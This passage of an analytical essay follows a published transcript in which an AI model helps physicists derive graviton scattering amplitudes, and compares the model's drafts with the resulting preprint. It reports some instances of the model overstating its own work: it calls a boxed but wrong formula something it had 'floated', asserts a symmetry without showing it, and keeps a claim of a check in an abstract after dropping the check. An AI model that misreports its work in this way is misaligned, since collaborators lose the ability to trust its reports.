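but it does not compare this with anything. The correct amplitude is |[12]|. Momentum conservation makes the three brackets equal in magnitude, so the guess amounts to 3|[12]|², which has the wrong power of the bracket as well as the wrong coefficient. For the four gravitons in the earlier example, the guess gives 1,278 instead of 24.

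Neither of the physicist's conditions could have revealed this error. The soft theorem compares each amplitude with the one for one graviton fewer, so it cannot detect an extra bracket that all the amplitudes share. Comparison with the known three-graviton amplitude would have revealed it immediately, and the pasted gluon paper, where A₁₂₃ = sg[12], contained a strong hint of what that amplitude should be. The model did not withdraw the formula until its seventh reply.

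### General momenta first

The physicist did not point out the error. The model's third reply ended with an offer to prove more about the decay kinematics, and the physicist answered, "Yes calculate outside of SD first. This is the first step." (The gluon paper's source code calls the decay kinematics SD.) The physicist was asking the model to find the amplitude for arbitrary half-collinear momenta before looking for a region where it simplifies.

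This was probably the most useful thing the physicist typed after the second prompt. The gluon paper proceeds in the same order, so the model could adapt its derivation at every step and had no reason to guess the final form. The fourth reply, after 34 minutes, contains nearly all of the general solution.

Its main ingredient is an identity for p². Take any set of gravitons and any spanning tree on them. Removing a link between gravitons u and v breaks the tree in two. Call the part that contains u A, and the part that contains v B. Then

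p² = the sum over the links (u,v) of ⟨uv⟩[A,B]

The formula for a row of gluons is the special case in which the tree is a single chain. We can prove the identity by expanding each [A,B] into brackets [ij] with i in A and j in B. Each [ij] appears once for every link on the tree path from i to j, multiplied by that link's ⟨uv⟩ = z_u − z_v. These differences telescope to z_i − z_j, which is ⟨ij⟩, so the right-hand side is the sum of ⟨ij⟩[ij] over all pairs, and that is p². In the chain 1–2–3, for example, [13] appears with both ⟨12⟩ and ⟨23⟩, which add up to ⟨13⟩. Guevara and colleagues give the same proof in an appendix to the graviton preprint.

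The identity explains why spanning trees solve the graviton recursion for generic momenta and why the recursion contains the square of [A,B]. One tree's contribution to the current is a product of factors [ij]/⟨ij⟩. When this product is multiplied by p², ⟨uv⟩ in each term of the identity cancels the denominator of one link, leaving a tree on A, a tree on B, and the factor [A,B][uv]. In the sum over all trees, each pair of smaller trees appears once for each link that could have joined them, and the sum of [uv] over those links is another [A,B]. The result is [A,B]² times the currents for A and B, as the recursion requires. The model had already given this argument in the third reply, before the faulty LSZ step.

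### Signs at every link

In the half-collinear regime every ⟨uv⟩ is zero, and the cancellation just described leaves a remainder. The master identity gives its value, with the identity for p² supplying the condition on the coefficients. The remainder is proportional to

V = the sum over spanning trees of the product over links of |[uv]| Θ(−[A,B]/[uv])

and V̄ is the same expression without the minus sign. One compares [uv] with [A,B] at each link of a tree, just as one compares brackets at each cut in a row of gluons. A tree counts towards V if these brackets have opposite signs at every link, and towards V̄ if they have the same sign at every link. If the signs agree at some links and disagree at others, the tree contributes to neither.

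For gluons there is only one tree, the chain, and each link contributes a sign instead of |[uv]|. The model's early argument that signs would become magnitudes was therefore correct, but its guess lacked the step functions, which eliminate many of the trees.

Because of the remainder V, the sum over trees no longer solves the recursion by itself. The cure is the one used for gluons, which is to let a group of half-collinear gravitons act as a single unit with its own weight. The fourth reply calls this weight a preamplitude, following the gluon paper, and writes it M̄. It is 1 for a single graviton and 0 for a pair. For a larger group S,

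M̄_S = −(the sum over all ways to divide S into three or more blocks of V × the product of the blocks' own M̄'s)

where V treats each block as one graviton carrying the block's total λ̃. A pair needs no correction because it has only one link. The two brackets compared there are both [12], so their signs always agree and V is zero. The first nontrivial case is M̄₁₂₃ = −V₁₂₃.

Gravitons can form a block in any combination, not only with neighbours, so one sums over set partitions, that is, over all ways to sort the gravitons into groups regardless of order. The amplitude is then

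M₁…ₙ = −(the sum over all ways to divide the gravitons into two or more blocks of (V − V̄) × the product of the blocks' M̄'s)

The fourth reply misapplies this formula by dividing all n gravitons into blocks, including the one with negative helicity. By momentum conservation, the λ̃'s of all n gravitons add up to zero, so any cut through a tree on all of them separates two parts with opposite total λ̃. The bracket of a spinor with its own negative is zero, so every step function has argument zero, V and V̄ become identical, and their difference vanishes. Taken literally, the fourth reply's formula makes all these amplitudes zero, which is the textbook claim that the project set out to correct.

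The model does not seem to have detected the contradiction. For three gravitons, it still listed an expression with two brackets in each term, which again contradicted the known amplitude. The original gluon formula divides only the n − 1 positive-helicity gluons, so this looks like a mistake in adapting the formula to gravitons rather than a misunderstanding of the method.

### The explicit LSZ step

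In its fourth reply, the model also stated, without a calculation, that LSZ reduction produces the combination V − V̄. In the next prompt, the first after the branch, the physicist asked it to verify this "by performing the explicit LSZ". The earlier derivation had failed at this step. In its fifth reply, the model did the calculation one tree at a time.

For each link, let b be ⟨uv⟩ multiplied by the sign of [uv]. The link's contribution to the current is then |[uv]|/(b + iε), with the same +iε for every link, which is the form that the master identity needs. Next, let a be −[A,B] multiplied by the sign of [uv]. In terms of these, the identity for p² becomes

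p² = −(the sum over links of a·b)

When LSZ reduction multiplies the current by p², the factor b in each term of the sum cancels the denominator of its own link, because b/(b + iε) is 1. Up to the overall factor −∏|[uv]|, this leaves

the sum over links of a / (the product of b′ + iε over all the other links)

which is the left-hand side of the master identity. The identity replaces it with delta functions times ∏Θ(a) − ∏Θ(−a). Since a is positive exactly when [A,B] and [uv] have opposite signs, the first product selects the trees that belong to V and the second selects those that belong to V̄. Adding up the trees gives V − V̄.

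The recursion produces V alone, while LSZ reduction produces both. The difference comes from the fraction 1/p² in the master identity. In the recursion, its coefficient is the product of all the [uv], and the other coefficients must have the same sign, which leaves one possibility at each link. LSZ reduction multiplies by p², which removes this fraction. The remaining coefficients only have to match each other in sign, so they can be all positive or all negative.

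The final line of the fifth reply is missing a delta function. It has n for n gravitons, but a half-collinear amplitude needs n + 1. The master identity carries an overall delta function that sets the sum of the a·b to zero, meaning that p² = 0. The model dropped it as redundant and remarked that the gluon paper glosses over the same issue. The model did not need to drop anything, because the four delta functions of momentum conservation, with the last graviton on its mass shell, already include one that sets p² to zero, and the master identity uses that one. Guevara and colleagues have the right number in the corresponding equation of the preprint. The coefficient V − V̄, which the physicist had asked about, is correct either way.

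### Three, four and five gravitons

The model then offered to combine the pieces for small numbers of gravitons, and the physicist accepted. In the sixth reply, the last graviton is the one with negative helicity and the blocks contain only the other n − 1, a correction the model made without comment. The recursion now matches the one in the preprint. The model had worked for just under three hours in total.

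With three gravitons, two have positive helicity, and one link connects them. V is zero and V̄ is |[12]|, so the amplitude is |[12]|, as expected.

For four gravitons, the three of positive helicity can form a pair and a single graviton, but pairs have weight zero. Only the division into three single gravitons contributes, and

M₁₂₃₄ = V̄₁₂₃ − V₁₂₃

Each of the two terms is a sum over the three possible trees. In the earlier example, with outgoing gravitons at z̃ = 0, 1 and 5, the brackets have magnitudes |[12]| = 1, |[13]| = 5 and |[23]| = 4. The chain 1–2–3 has weight 1 × 4 = 4, 1–3–2 has weight 5 × 4 = 20, and 2–1–3 has weight 1 × 5 = 5. The first two trees have matching signs at both links, so they count towards V̄. In the third tree, cutting the link between 1 and 2 leaves graviton 2 on one side and gravitons 1 and 3 on the other. The bracket [1+3, 2] is 3, whereas [12] is −1. The signs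 differ at this link but match at the other, so the tree contributes to neither term. The amplitude is therefore 4 + 20 = 24, whereas a plain sum over all three trees would give 29.

V matters for other momenta. Suppose gravitons 1 and 2 are outgoing with ω = 1 and z̃ = 0 and 4, while gravitons 3 and 4 are incoming with ω = −1 and z̃ = 1 and 3. Then the chain 1–2–3, with weight 12, counts towards V̄, and the chain 1–3–2, with weight 3, counts towards V because its signs are opposite at both links. The remaining tree is mixed, so the amplitude is 12 − 3 = 9.

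The sixth reply rewrites the four-graviton result in terms of signs:

M₁₂₃₄ = ½ { |[12]| |[23]| ( sg([1,2+3]/[12]) + sg([1+2,3]/[23]) )
 + |[13]| |[23]| ( sg([1,2+3]/[13]) + sg([2,1+3]/[23]) )
 + |[12]| |[13]| ( sg([1+3,2]/[12]) + sg([1+2,3]/[13]) ) }

Graviton 4 does not appear in this expression, so it is far from obvious that one can exchange it with any of the others, as the physicist's first condition demands. Guevara and colleagues obtain the much shorter form quoted earlier by what they describe as "some algebraic manipulation". It takes only a few lines. Two of the terms contain the sign of [1, 2+3], and together they are

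½ |[23]| ([12] + [13]) sg[1, 2+3] = ½ |[23]| |[1, 2+3]| = ½ |[23]| |[14]|

where the last step uses momentum conservation. The other four terms combine in the same way into ½ |[12]| |[34]| and ½ |[13]| |[24]|. The sum treats all four gravitons alike, and it gives 24 and 9 for the two examples, in agreement with the trees. The published conversation does not contain this version. The model left the result in its longer form and simply asserted that the symmetry holds.

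Five gravitons are the first case in which blocks of more than one contribute. One can divide the four positive-helicity gravitons into two or more blocks in 14 ways, but nine of these include a pair and vanish. The remaining five are the division into single gravitons and the four divisions into one graviton and a group of three. With M̄ = −V for each group of three, the amplitude is

M₁₂₃₄₅ = V̄₁₂₃₄ − V₁₂₃₄ − |[15]| V₂₃₄ − |[25]| V₁₃₄ − |[35]| V₁₂₄ − |[45]| V₁₂₃

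The sixth reply and the preprint agree on this result, apart from a use of momentum conservation that introduces the label 5. The full expression has 44 terms, because V̄₁₂₃₄ and V₁₂₃₄ each contain 16 trees and the other four V's contain three each.

In the preprint, Guevara and colleagues expand the recursion into one explicit sum, with a term for every way of merging the n − 1 positive-helicity gravitons in stages. The final merger joins two or more blocks and contributes −(V − V̄), while each earlier merger joins at least three and contributes −V. The number of terms grows exponentially with n, so the recursion alone does not make larger amplitudes manageable. The preprint leaves open whether the general formula can be simplified.

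## Finding the region where the formula becomes simple

The model ended its sixth reply with a list of next steps that followed the gluon paper: choose a special range of momenta, show that V vanishes there, let the recursion collapse, and evaluate what is left. The physicist replied, "ok do the 'next natural step' then". The model's guess for the final formula was still the plain sum over spanning trees from its second reply.

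The closed formula took three more replies, for which the model thought for 30, 27 and 20 minutes.

### One graviton in, the rest out

The obvious region to try was the decay kinematics, where the negative-helicity graviton n comes in and the other n − 1 gravitons go out. In the usual frame, this means ωₙ is negative and all the other ω's are positive.

In Klein signature, a change of frame can turn an outgoing particle into an incoming one. The gluon paper, whose source text opens the transcript that OpenAI published, therefore requires only that the signs be as described in at least one frame. If the λ̃'s are pictured as arrows in a plane, this means that a straight line through the origin separates λ̃ₙ from all the others.

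Momentum conservation fixes the incoming graviton completely:

ωₙ = −(ω₁ + … + ωₙ₋₁)

z̃ₙ = (ω₁z̃₁ + … + ωₙ₋₁z̃ₙ₋₁) / (ω₁ + … + ωₙ₋₁)

So z̃ₙ is the average of the outgoing z̃'s, weighted by ω. The rest of the derivation depends on which outgoing gravitons have z̃ above this average and which have z̃ below it.

### Why V vanishes

Recall that a tree contributes to V only if [uv] and [A,B] have opposite signs at every link (u,v), where A and B are the parts on the u side and the v side of the link. For outgoing gravitons the brackets are

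[uv] = ω_u ω_v (z̃_u − z̃_v),  [A,B] = Ω_A Ω_B (z̃_A − z̃_B)

where Ω_A is the total ω of part A and z̃_A is its weighted average. Since all the ω's are positive, the two signs agree whenever the end of the link with the larger z̃ belongs to the part with the larger average. One would expect this to be the usual situation, and the model proved that it happens at least once in every tree. Its proof rests on the identity

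the sum over links of Ω_A Ω_B (z̃_A − z̃_B)(z̃_u − z̃_v) = the sum over pairs of ω_i ω_j (z̃_i − z̃_j)²

The right-hand side is positive unless all the z̃'s coincide, so the signs agree for at least one link of every tree. As in the gluon proof, this makes V zero.

The gluon paper uses a "weighted-variance identity" of this kind for gluons in a row, but doesn't write it out. The model stated the version for trees and proved it from scratch. A new proof wasn't necessary, because this is the identity for p² from the model's fourth reply with z̃ in place of z. The proof of that identity uses only the fact that ⟨uv⟩ is a difference, z_u − z_v, which telescopes along a path, so the same proof works for z̃_u − z̃_v.

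In the earlier example, with ω = 1 and z̃ = 0, 1 and 5, the right-hand side is 1 + 25 + 16 = 42. On the left, the two links of each tree also sum to 42: 6 + 36 for 1–2–3, 30 + 12 for 1–3–2, and −3 + 45 for 2–1–3. The −3 comes from the link between 1 and 2 in the last tree, where the signs are opposite, but the term from the other link always offsets it.

### What is left of the recursion

The recursion now collapses as it did for gluons. A group of outgoing gravitons has a positive total ω, so V vanishes for groups as well as for single gravitons, and every weight M̄ for a group of two or more is zero. Only the division into single gravitons survives, and it gives

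M₁…ₙ = V̄₁…ₙ₋₁

For five gravitons, this reduces 44 terms to the 16 trees in V̄₁₂₃₄.

Because λ̃_B = −λ̃ₙ − λ̃_A, one can also replace [A,B] with [n,A]. The model's result for the decay kinematics was then

M₁…ₙ = the sum over spanning trees on the outgoing gravitons of the product over links of |[uv]| Θ([n,A]/[uv])

For gluons, Guevara and colleagues had used the same three steps to obtain a product of n − 2 factors, without restricting the momenta further. For gravitons, the steps give a sum over (n − 1)ⁿ⁻³ trees, or 4,782,969 trees for ten gravitons. The step functions remove some of these trees, but finding out which ones requires examining each tree.

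At the end of this reply, under the heading "One correction to something I floated earlier", the model withdrew its old formula. It explained that the step functions do not disappear, so the plain sum over trees is not correct in general. "Floated" understates the earlier claim, because the model's third reply had boxed the formula as the result of a derivation. The correction also doesn't mention that the old formula wrongly included the incoming graviton in the trees, an error that affected the four-graviton example far more than the missing step functions did.

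The model added that the plain sum would still hold in a special part of the decay kinematics, but no such part exists when three or more gravitons go out. The tree that links every other graviton directly to the one with the lowest z̃ counts only if all those others lie above the average. The tree that links every other graviton directly to the one with the highest z̃ counts only if all those others lie below the average. A graviton between the lowest and the highest cannot meet both conditions, so at least one of these trees is always missing.

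### A theorem that did not apply

The physicist's next prompt was "use the matrix tree thm to simplify your expression on Rn", where Rn stands for the decay kinematics.

The matrix-tree theorem starts from a weight w_ij for every pair of points i and j. These weights define a square matrix, the Laplacian, whose entry in row i and column j is −w_ij when i ≠ j, and whose ith diagonal entry is the sum of all the weights at point i. If any one row and the corresponding column are deleted, the determinant of the remaining matrix is the sum over all spanning trees of the product of the weights on their links. *Graphs, determinants and gravity amplitudes* (2012), by Bo Feng and Song He, recovers Cayley's count of nⁿ⁻² trees on n points by setting every weight to 1. Computing the determinant is far quicker than listing the trees.

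The model replied that the theorem does not apply to its expression. The theorem requires one fixed weight for each pair of gravitons, but here the weight of a link depends on the rest of the tree, because the step function contains A. In the four-graviton example, the link between gravitons 1 and 2 has |[12]| = 1. It keeps this weight in the chain 1–2–3, where removing it separates graviton 1 from the other two. In the tree 2–1–3, removing the same link separates graviton 2 from the other two, and the step function is zero, so w₁₂ would have to be 0 instead of 1.

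This answer was right, and better than the model's earlier one, which applied the theorem to an incorrect formula. The model also offered some substitutes, including a determinant for the current before LSZ reduction. The determinant is correct and gives the amplitude as a limit, but it does not make the amplitude easier to evaluate. Another substitute was an upper bound. Because the step functions only remove positive terms, the amplitude can never exceed the plain sum over trees on the outgoing gravitons.

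Most usefully, the model wrote near the end of its reply that the sum would become a determinant again, with modified weights, if the momenta made each step function depend only on its own link. It said this could happen in "very constrained" configurations but did not construct one.

Guevara and colleagues mention the obstacle in a footnote to the preprint and say it "precludes the existence of a simple Hodges formula". (Andrew Hodges found a determinant formula for graviton amplitudes with two negative helicities.) This claim is slightly stronger than the argument supports. The model showed that the theorem does not apply to this sum, but another way of writing the amplitude might still lead to a determinant. The four-graviton amplitude also begins as a sum over trees with step functions, and it simplifies for all momenta without the theorem.

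### One outlier

At the end of its eighth reply, the model offered to redo the LSZ reduction in terms of determinants. The physicist instead asked whether V̄ simplifies further under extra conditions, such as "a particular ordering of the zbar" (z̃ in the notation used here). The prompt ended with "precision is key".

The condition that the model found is that exactly one outgoing graviton has a z̃ above the average z̃ₙ. It gave this graviton, the outlier, the label n − 1, and numbered the others in order of increasing z̃:

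z̃₁ < z̃₂ < … < z̃ₙ₋₂ < z̃ₙ < z̃ₙ₋₁

This is the outlier chamber, where a chamber is a range of momenta in which a single formula holds. Numbering the outgoing gravitons in order is only a convenience, since relabelling them does not change the amplitude. The condition that matters is that z̃ₙ lies between the z̃ value of one outgoing graviton and those of all the others, like the pivot of a plank on which one weight balances all the rest.

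The condition is useful because it settles the sign of [n,A] for every possible group A. To prove this, the model assigned each outgoing graviton a "charge".

c_i = ω_i (z̃_i − z̃ₙ)

which is the turning effect of the corresponding weight. The charges add up to zero because z̃ₙ is the balance point. The bracket [n,A] is |ωₙ| times the sum of the charges in A, so it has the same sign as that sum.

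In the outlier chamber, every charge is negative except the outlier's. If A does not contain the outlier, its charges are all negative, and so is [n,A]. If A contains the outlier but not all the outgoing gravitons, the charges left out have a negative total. Since all the charges sum to zero, the total for A must be positive. The sign of [n,A] therefore depends only on whether A contains the outlier.

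The preprint leaves this step to the reader, with the remark that one can "convince oneself" of it. The transcript contains a short proof.

### Increasing trees

For a link between gravitons u and v with u < v, [uv] is negative because the labels follow the order of the z̃'s. The step function Θ([n,A]/[uv]), where A is the part of the tree that contains u, equals 1 if [n,A] is also negative, which happens when the outlier is not in A. The link therefore counts only if the outlier is on the same side as v.

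The trees that survive are those in which the labels go up at every step along the links from each graviton to the outlier. Mathematicians call these increasing trees, and the outlier is their root.

In an increasing tree, each of the gravitons 1 to n − 2 has exactly one link that leads towards the outlier, and that link must go to a graviton with a higher label. The link from graviton 1 has n − 2 possible endpoints, the link from graviton 2 has n − 3, and so on, down to the link from graviton n − 2, which can go only to the outlier. Multiplying these numbers gives (n − 2)! increasing trees. For five gravitons this leaves 6 trees out of 16, and for ten it leaves 40,320 out of the 4.8 million.

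### From a sum over trees to a product

The directed version of the matrix-tree theorem now applies to the sum. In this version the links are arrows, and the weight of an arrow from i to j may differ from that of the arrow from j to i. The diagonal entry for point i is the total weight of the arrows that leave i. Deleting the row and column of the root leaves a matrix whose determinant is the sum over all trees whose arrows lead to the root.

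In the outlier chamber, arrows run only from a lower label to a higher one, and the arrow from i to j has weight |[ij]|. The Laplacian Q is therefore

Q_ij = −|[ij]| for i < j

Q_ij = 0 for i > j

Q_ii = |[i, i+1]| + |[i, i+2]| + … + |[i, n−1]|

All the entries below the diagonal are zero. The determinant of such a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so

M₁…ₙ = the product over i from 1 to n − 2 of ( the sum over j from i + 1 to n − 1 of |[ij]| )

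This is the closed formula. For five gravitons it reads

M₁₂₃₄₅ = ( |[12]| + |[13]| + |[14]| ) ( |[23]| + |[24]| ) |[34]|

For ten gravitons one needs only 36 brackets, a few additions and a product of eight factors.

The four-graviton example lies in the outlier chamber because only graviton 3, at z̃ = 5, is above the average of 2. The charges are −2, −1 and 3. Two of the three trees, the chains 1–2–3 and 1–3–2, are increasing, and their weights of 4 and 20 add up to the amplitude of 24.

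In the remaining tree, 2–1–3, the route from graviton 2 to the outlier first goes down to graviton 1, so this tree drops out. After the deletion, Q has the rows (6, −1) and (0, 4), and the product formula also gives (1 + 5) × 4 = 6 × 4 = 24.

The formula does not depend on the order of the gravitons below the average, although it appears to. Momentum conservation implies that the brackets of any graviton i with all the others add up to zero, so the positive and negative brackets have totals of equal size. For a graviton below the average, the negative brackets are exactly those in its factor of the product. The factor is therefore half the sum of |[ij]| over all the other gravitons j, including the incoming one. In the example, the factors are ½(1 + 5 + 6) = 6 and ½(1 + 4 + 3) = 4. Guevara and colleagues use this form to state the result for every ordering of the gravitons below the average.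 The same half-sum multiplies the smaller amplitude in the soft theorem, which is why they describe the formula as a product of soft factors. They also derive the formula from the Lw₁₊∞ symmetry.

### Beyond one outlier

The model pointed out that the mirror image also works, with one outgoing graviton below the average and all the others above it. For four gravitons, these two cases cover all the decay kinematics apart from borderline momenta, because with three outgoing gravitons, either exactly one is above the average or exactly one is below it.

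The restriction matters from five gravitons on, because the four outgoing ones can split two and two. Suppose that they all have ω = 1, with z̃ = 0, 1, 4 and 7, so that the average is 3. V still vanishes. Checking each of the 16 trees shows that eight survive, and their weights add up to 516. The product formula, which doesn't hold here, would give 12 × 9 × 3 = 324.

In this case, checking for a single graviton is no longer enough to determine the sign of [n,A], because a group that contains one graviton from each side of the average can have either sign, depending on the values of ω and z̃. The model suggested looking at two outliers next. It conjectured that, with some extra inequalities, the amplitude might become a sum over forests (collections of separate trees) rooted at the outliers. The physicist asked it to write the paper instead, and the preprint does not take the idea further.

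### How surprising was the technique?

In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 Pro solved the problem with "a beautiful and surprising technique (the directed matrix-tree theorem)". The theorem was already known in this part of physics. *Graphs, determinants and gravity amplitudes* had used the ordinary version to connect Hodges' determinant with an older formula that sums over trees. The directed version, for trees with a root, appears in *Twistor-strings and gravity tree amplitudes* (2012), and *Conformal and Einstein gravity from twistor actions* (2013) applied a generalisation to forests.

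The physicists had good reason to know this literature. *Twistor actions for gauge theory and gravity* (2013) calls the summing of weighted forests "a natural operation in algebraic combinatorics". It also discusses a twistor-string theory whose tree diagrams give the amplitudes of Einstein gravity. Skinner, one of the preprint's authors, constructed that theory. An appendix to the preprint reviews spanning trees and Hodges' formula for amplitudes with two negative helicities. The surprise may have been that the theorem became useful again after LSZ reduction had filled the sum with step functions, since the physicists probably already knew that it has a use in gravity.

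Once it is known that only increasing trees survive, the last step to the product formula takes a line or two and needs neither the theorem nor a determinant. Each graviton below the outlier is linked to one partner with a higher label, and each partner can be chosen independently. The links can never form a loop, because the labels always go up. Every set of choices therefore gives an increasing tree, and every increasing tree comes from one set of choices. For four gravitons, multiplying out (|[12]| + |[13]|) |[23]| gives one term for each tree.

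It was harder to find a condition under which only increasing trees survive. The theorem may have helped, since it requires weights that do not depend on the rest of the tree. The model had identified this as the missing property in its eighth reply, and the weights have it under the outlier condition.

### Who contributed what

In the published conversation, the model was the first to mention the matrix-tree theorem. It did so in its second reply, but connected the theorem to an incorrect formula. The physicist raised the theorem again after the seventh reply, when the model had a correct formula that the theorem might apply to.

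The idea of restricting the momenta further has a more mixed origin. The gluon paper had already shown that a restriction can shorten a long expression. In its seventh reply, the model wrote that its sum would not collapse any further without "additional kinematic restrictions", and in its eighth it described what such a restriction would have to do. But it did not pursue the idea either time, and the next step it proposed would only have rewritten the result in another form. The physicist asked it to look for a restriction and suggested an ordering of the z̃'s.

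How much that suggestion helped depends on what the physicist meant. Ordering only the outgoing gravitons restricts nothing, because one can always relabel them. If the ordering includes the incoming graviton, z̃ₙ can fall into any of n − 2 gaps between the outgoing values, and the simple formula holds in the highest and lowest gaps. On this reading, the suggestion left only a short list of cases to try, without specifying which would work or why.

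The model supplied the rest in one reply: the outlier condition, the proof that it fixes the sign of [n,A], the increasing trees and the product formula. The preprint gives essentially the same argument. On the published evidence, the model did most of the work on the key step, in response to a well-chosen question. Without the earlier chats, it is unclear whether the physicist proposed an ordering on instinct or because one had already helped.

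## From the model's draft to the published preprint

After the ninth reply, the physicist began the next prompt with "We have acquired a vast knowledge" and asked the model to regenerate the gluon paper with gravitons in place of gluons.

The physicist then sent three short messages of instructions. The new paper was to follow the gluon paper's structure and notation as closely as possible and use the outlier chamber. The physicist asked the model to replace the checks that involve colour with symmetry under relabelling and the leading and subleading soft theorems. The introduction needed only a few short paragraphs for now. The physicist also reminded the model that the soft factor contains a ½, which means the physicist had accepted the correction from the sixth reply. The model could print uncertain steps in red.

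### Three rounds of writing

The model thought for 37 minutes and returned a complete LaTeX document, with a title, an abstract, two main sections and two appendices. It had copied the list of five authors from the gluon paper and made up an acknowledgment to unnamed colleagues. Most of the rest was reorganised from derivations in its earlier replies.

The physicist then asked the model to skip the general decay kinematics and "go straight to" the outlier chamber, with the five-graviton amplitude as a motivating example. The second draft came 18 minutes later and is tighter. But its five-graviton example only states the product formula's result without evaluating the recursion, so it does little to motivate the formula.

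Skipping the decay kinematics also had a cost. The first draft proves that V vanishes whenever one graviton comes in and the rest go out, and gives the amplitude there as a single sum over trees. In the preprint, Guevara and colleagues state both results only for the outlier chamber, although their proof that V vanishes uses nothing except the positive ω's of the outgoing gravitons. A reader who wants the amplitude for two gravitons above the average and two below will find only the general recursion in the preprint, while the first draft has a sum over 16 trees. (The preprint also uses "decay region" in a narrower sense, for the outlier chamber together with its reorderings.)

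The physicist's last request in the published conversation was for an interlude on amplitudes with two negative helicities that would introduce the notation for trees and mention Hodges' determinant. The model took 20 minutes to write it. The interlude gives the known formula for these amplitudes as a sum over spanning trees in which each link contributes [ij]/⟨ij⟩. For half-collinear momenta, it replaces this fraction with [ij]²/(p² + iε), where p is the momentum of the pair. The new amplitudes are therefore built from the same ingredients as the familiar ones, with the iε retained. The transcript ends there and contains no version of the paper that combines all three pieces.

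### What the physicists kept

The preprint dates from 4 March, and its authors posted a revision on 9 March. The revised text still shares much with the model's drafts, including the title. The first sentence of the abstract differs by one verb, "revisited" for "reconsidered", and the model had taken that sentence from the gluon paper. The recursion, the definitions of V and V̄, and the weights M̄ are the same, including the symbols. The three steps leading to the product formula are also the same, as is the matrix Q whose determinant gives it. The drafts had also restored the delta function missing from the model's fifth reply.

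The preprint's wording suggests that the physicists worked from both drafts. The section on the outlier chamber follows the second draft. The appendix that derives the recursion follows the first, which gives a full proof of the identity for p² where the second has only a sentence. This appendix still calls the graviton current "planar", a word that suits the ordered diagrams of gluons but makes no sense for gravitons. The word appears in the first draft, but the model had removed it from the second.

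The preprint omits some of the model's text. The draft's first appendix re-derived the master identity, but the preprint cites the gluon paper for it. The interlude became an appendix, with Hodges' formula reduced to a sentence.

The preprint's introduction is new. Guevara and colleagues open with the puzzle in self-dual gravity, while the model's drafts open with general remarks about scattering amplitudes, as expected given the instruction to leave the introduction for later. The drafts therefore largely omit the physical motivation for the result. They also leave the four-graviton amplitude in terms of V and V̄ instead of giving its short, symmetric form.

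### A prefactor with the wrong powers

The drafts also contain an error in the prefactor that multiplies the stripped amplitude outside the special frame. The error can be found by counting powers, and the preprint corrects it.

Multiplying a graviton's λ by a positive number t and dividing its λ̃ by t must multiply the amplitude by t⁻⁴ for positive helicity and by t⁴ for negative helicity. Physicists call this exponent the little-group weight. For gluons, the weights are −2 and 2, respectively.

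The gluon paper, in which gluon 1 has negative helicity, has the prefactor

⟨r1⟩ⁿ⁺¹ / ( ⟨r2⟩ ⟨r3⟩ ⋯ ⟨rn⟩ )

where r is a reference spinor. The model squared this and relabelled the particles so that graviton n has negative helicity:

⟨rn⟩²⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ / ( ⟨r1⟩² ⟨r2⟩² ⋯ ⟨r, n−1⟩² )

For a positive-helicity graviton a, the prefactor contributes −2 to the weight, and the delta function δ(⟨an⟩) contributes −1 because δ(tx) = δ(x)/t. The other factors contribute nothing because each λ̃ in them is multiplied by its own ⟨ri⟩, and rescaling leaves that product unchanged. The total is therefore −3 instead of the required −4. For the negative-helicity graviton, the prefactor contributes 2(n + 1) and the n − 1 delta functions contribute −1 each, so the total is n + 3, or 7 with four gravitons, instead of the required 4.

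In the preprint Guevara and colleagues have

⟨rn⟩ⁿ⁺³ / ( ⟨r1⟩³ ⟨r2⟩³ ⋯ ⟨r, n−1⟩³ )

which gives −3 − 1 = −4 for each positive-helicity graviton and (n + 3) − (n − 1) = 4 for the other, as required.

A graviton's polarization is the product of two gluon polarizations and all the required weights double, so squaring the prefactor was a natural guess. It was wrong because the delta functions appear only once in both theories, which means the prefactor has to supply the whole difference in weights. The mistake affected nothing else, because in the frame used for the calculations every ⟨ri⟩ equals 1 and the prefactor disappears. The model repeated the error in the second draft and did not mark it in red in either draft.

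A nearby footnote in the preprint seems to contain a small error of its own. It gives the weight of the stripped amplitude M in r as n − 1. But M is built from products of n − 2 brackets, and outside the special frame each bracket carries two powers of r, so its weight is 2(n − 2), which equals n − 1 only for three gravitons. A weight of 2(n − 2) also cancels the scaling of the other factors, as it must, since the full amplitude cannot depend on r.

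### The equation in red

The model did mark the subleading soft theorem in red. This theorem gives the next-order correction to the leading soft theorem when one graviton, s, has very little energy. The model wrote the correction as a sum over the other gravitons i of ½|[si]| times a derivative, which measures how the amplitude without s changes when λ̃ᵢ shifts in the direction of λ̃ₛ.

In the first draft, a red sentence after the equation begins "We have checked". The model replaced it in the second draft with a sentence that begins "A complete derivation of", apparently dropping the claim of a check. The second draft's abstract nonetheless lists the subleading theorem among the properties the result obeys. The model may have been imitating the gluon abstract, in which Guevara and colleagues say their formula satisfies Weinberg's soft theorem.

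The preprint includes the red equation only as part of a stronger statement, which is the basis for the preprint's largest new section.

### Writing out the general solution

A smaller addition is equation (B11) of the preprint, the explicit sum described earlier, with one term for each way of merging the positive-helicity gravitons in stages. The sum has one term for four gravitons, five terms for five gravitons, 16 for six, and 112 for seven. Because every V is itself a sum over spanning trees, the formula saves no work, but it shows that the recursion has a closed solution for any half-collinear momenta.

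This was probably not a large step for the physicists. The source text of the gluon paper, which opens the transcript OpenAI published, promises that later work will give a "longer general formula" outside the decay kinematics. The graviton preprint mentions that a similar formula exists for gluons.

### Building the amplitudes from a symmetry

The other major addition derives the product formula from the Lw₁₊∞ symmetry without using the recursion. The preprint presents this derivation first and the model's argument as a second derivation. The rearrangement left a few traces, such as a reference to the wrong equation after the five-graviton example.

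A symmetry constrains amplitudes through equations called Ward identities. The Lw₁₊∞ identity relates an amplitude with n gravitons to amplitudes with n − 1. Guevara, Himwich and Miller had shown in 2025 that it generates all the graviton amplitudes with two negative helicities. In that case, adding a positive-helicity graviton s gives

M̃₁…ₙ = the sum over i ≠ s of [si]² / ((pₛ + pᵢ)² + iε) × M̃⁽ⁱ⁾

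where M̃ is the amplitude without its momentum-conserving delta function, and M̃⁽ⁱ⁾ is the amplitude of the other n − 1 gravitons after λ̃ᵢ has become λ̃ᵢ + λ̃ₛ. In effect, each of the other gravitons takes a turn at absorbing graviton s.

Guevara and colleagues assume that the same identity holds for single-minus amplitudes. In the half-collinear regime, each fraction then contributes through its delta function, and for the stripped amplitude the identity becomes

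M₁…ₙ = ½ × the sum over i ≠ s of |[si]| M⁽ⁱ⁾

Expanding the right-hand side in powers of λ̃ₛ gives a tower of soft theorems. The first term is the leading soft theorem, and the second has the form of the equation the model printed in red. So if the identity is right, the red equation was probably right too.

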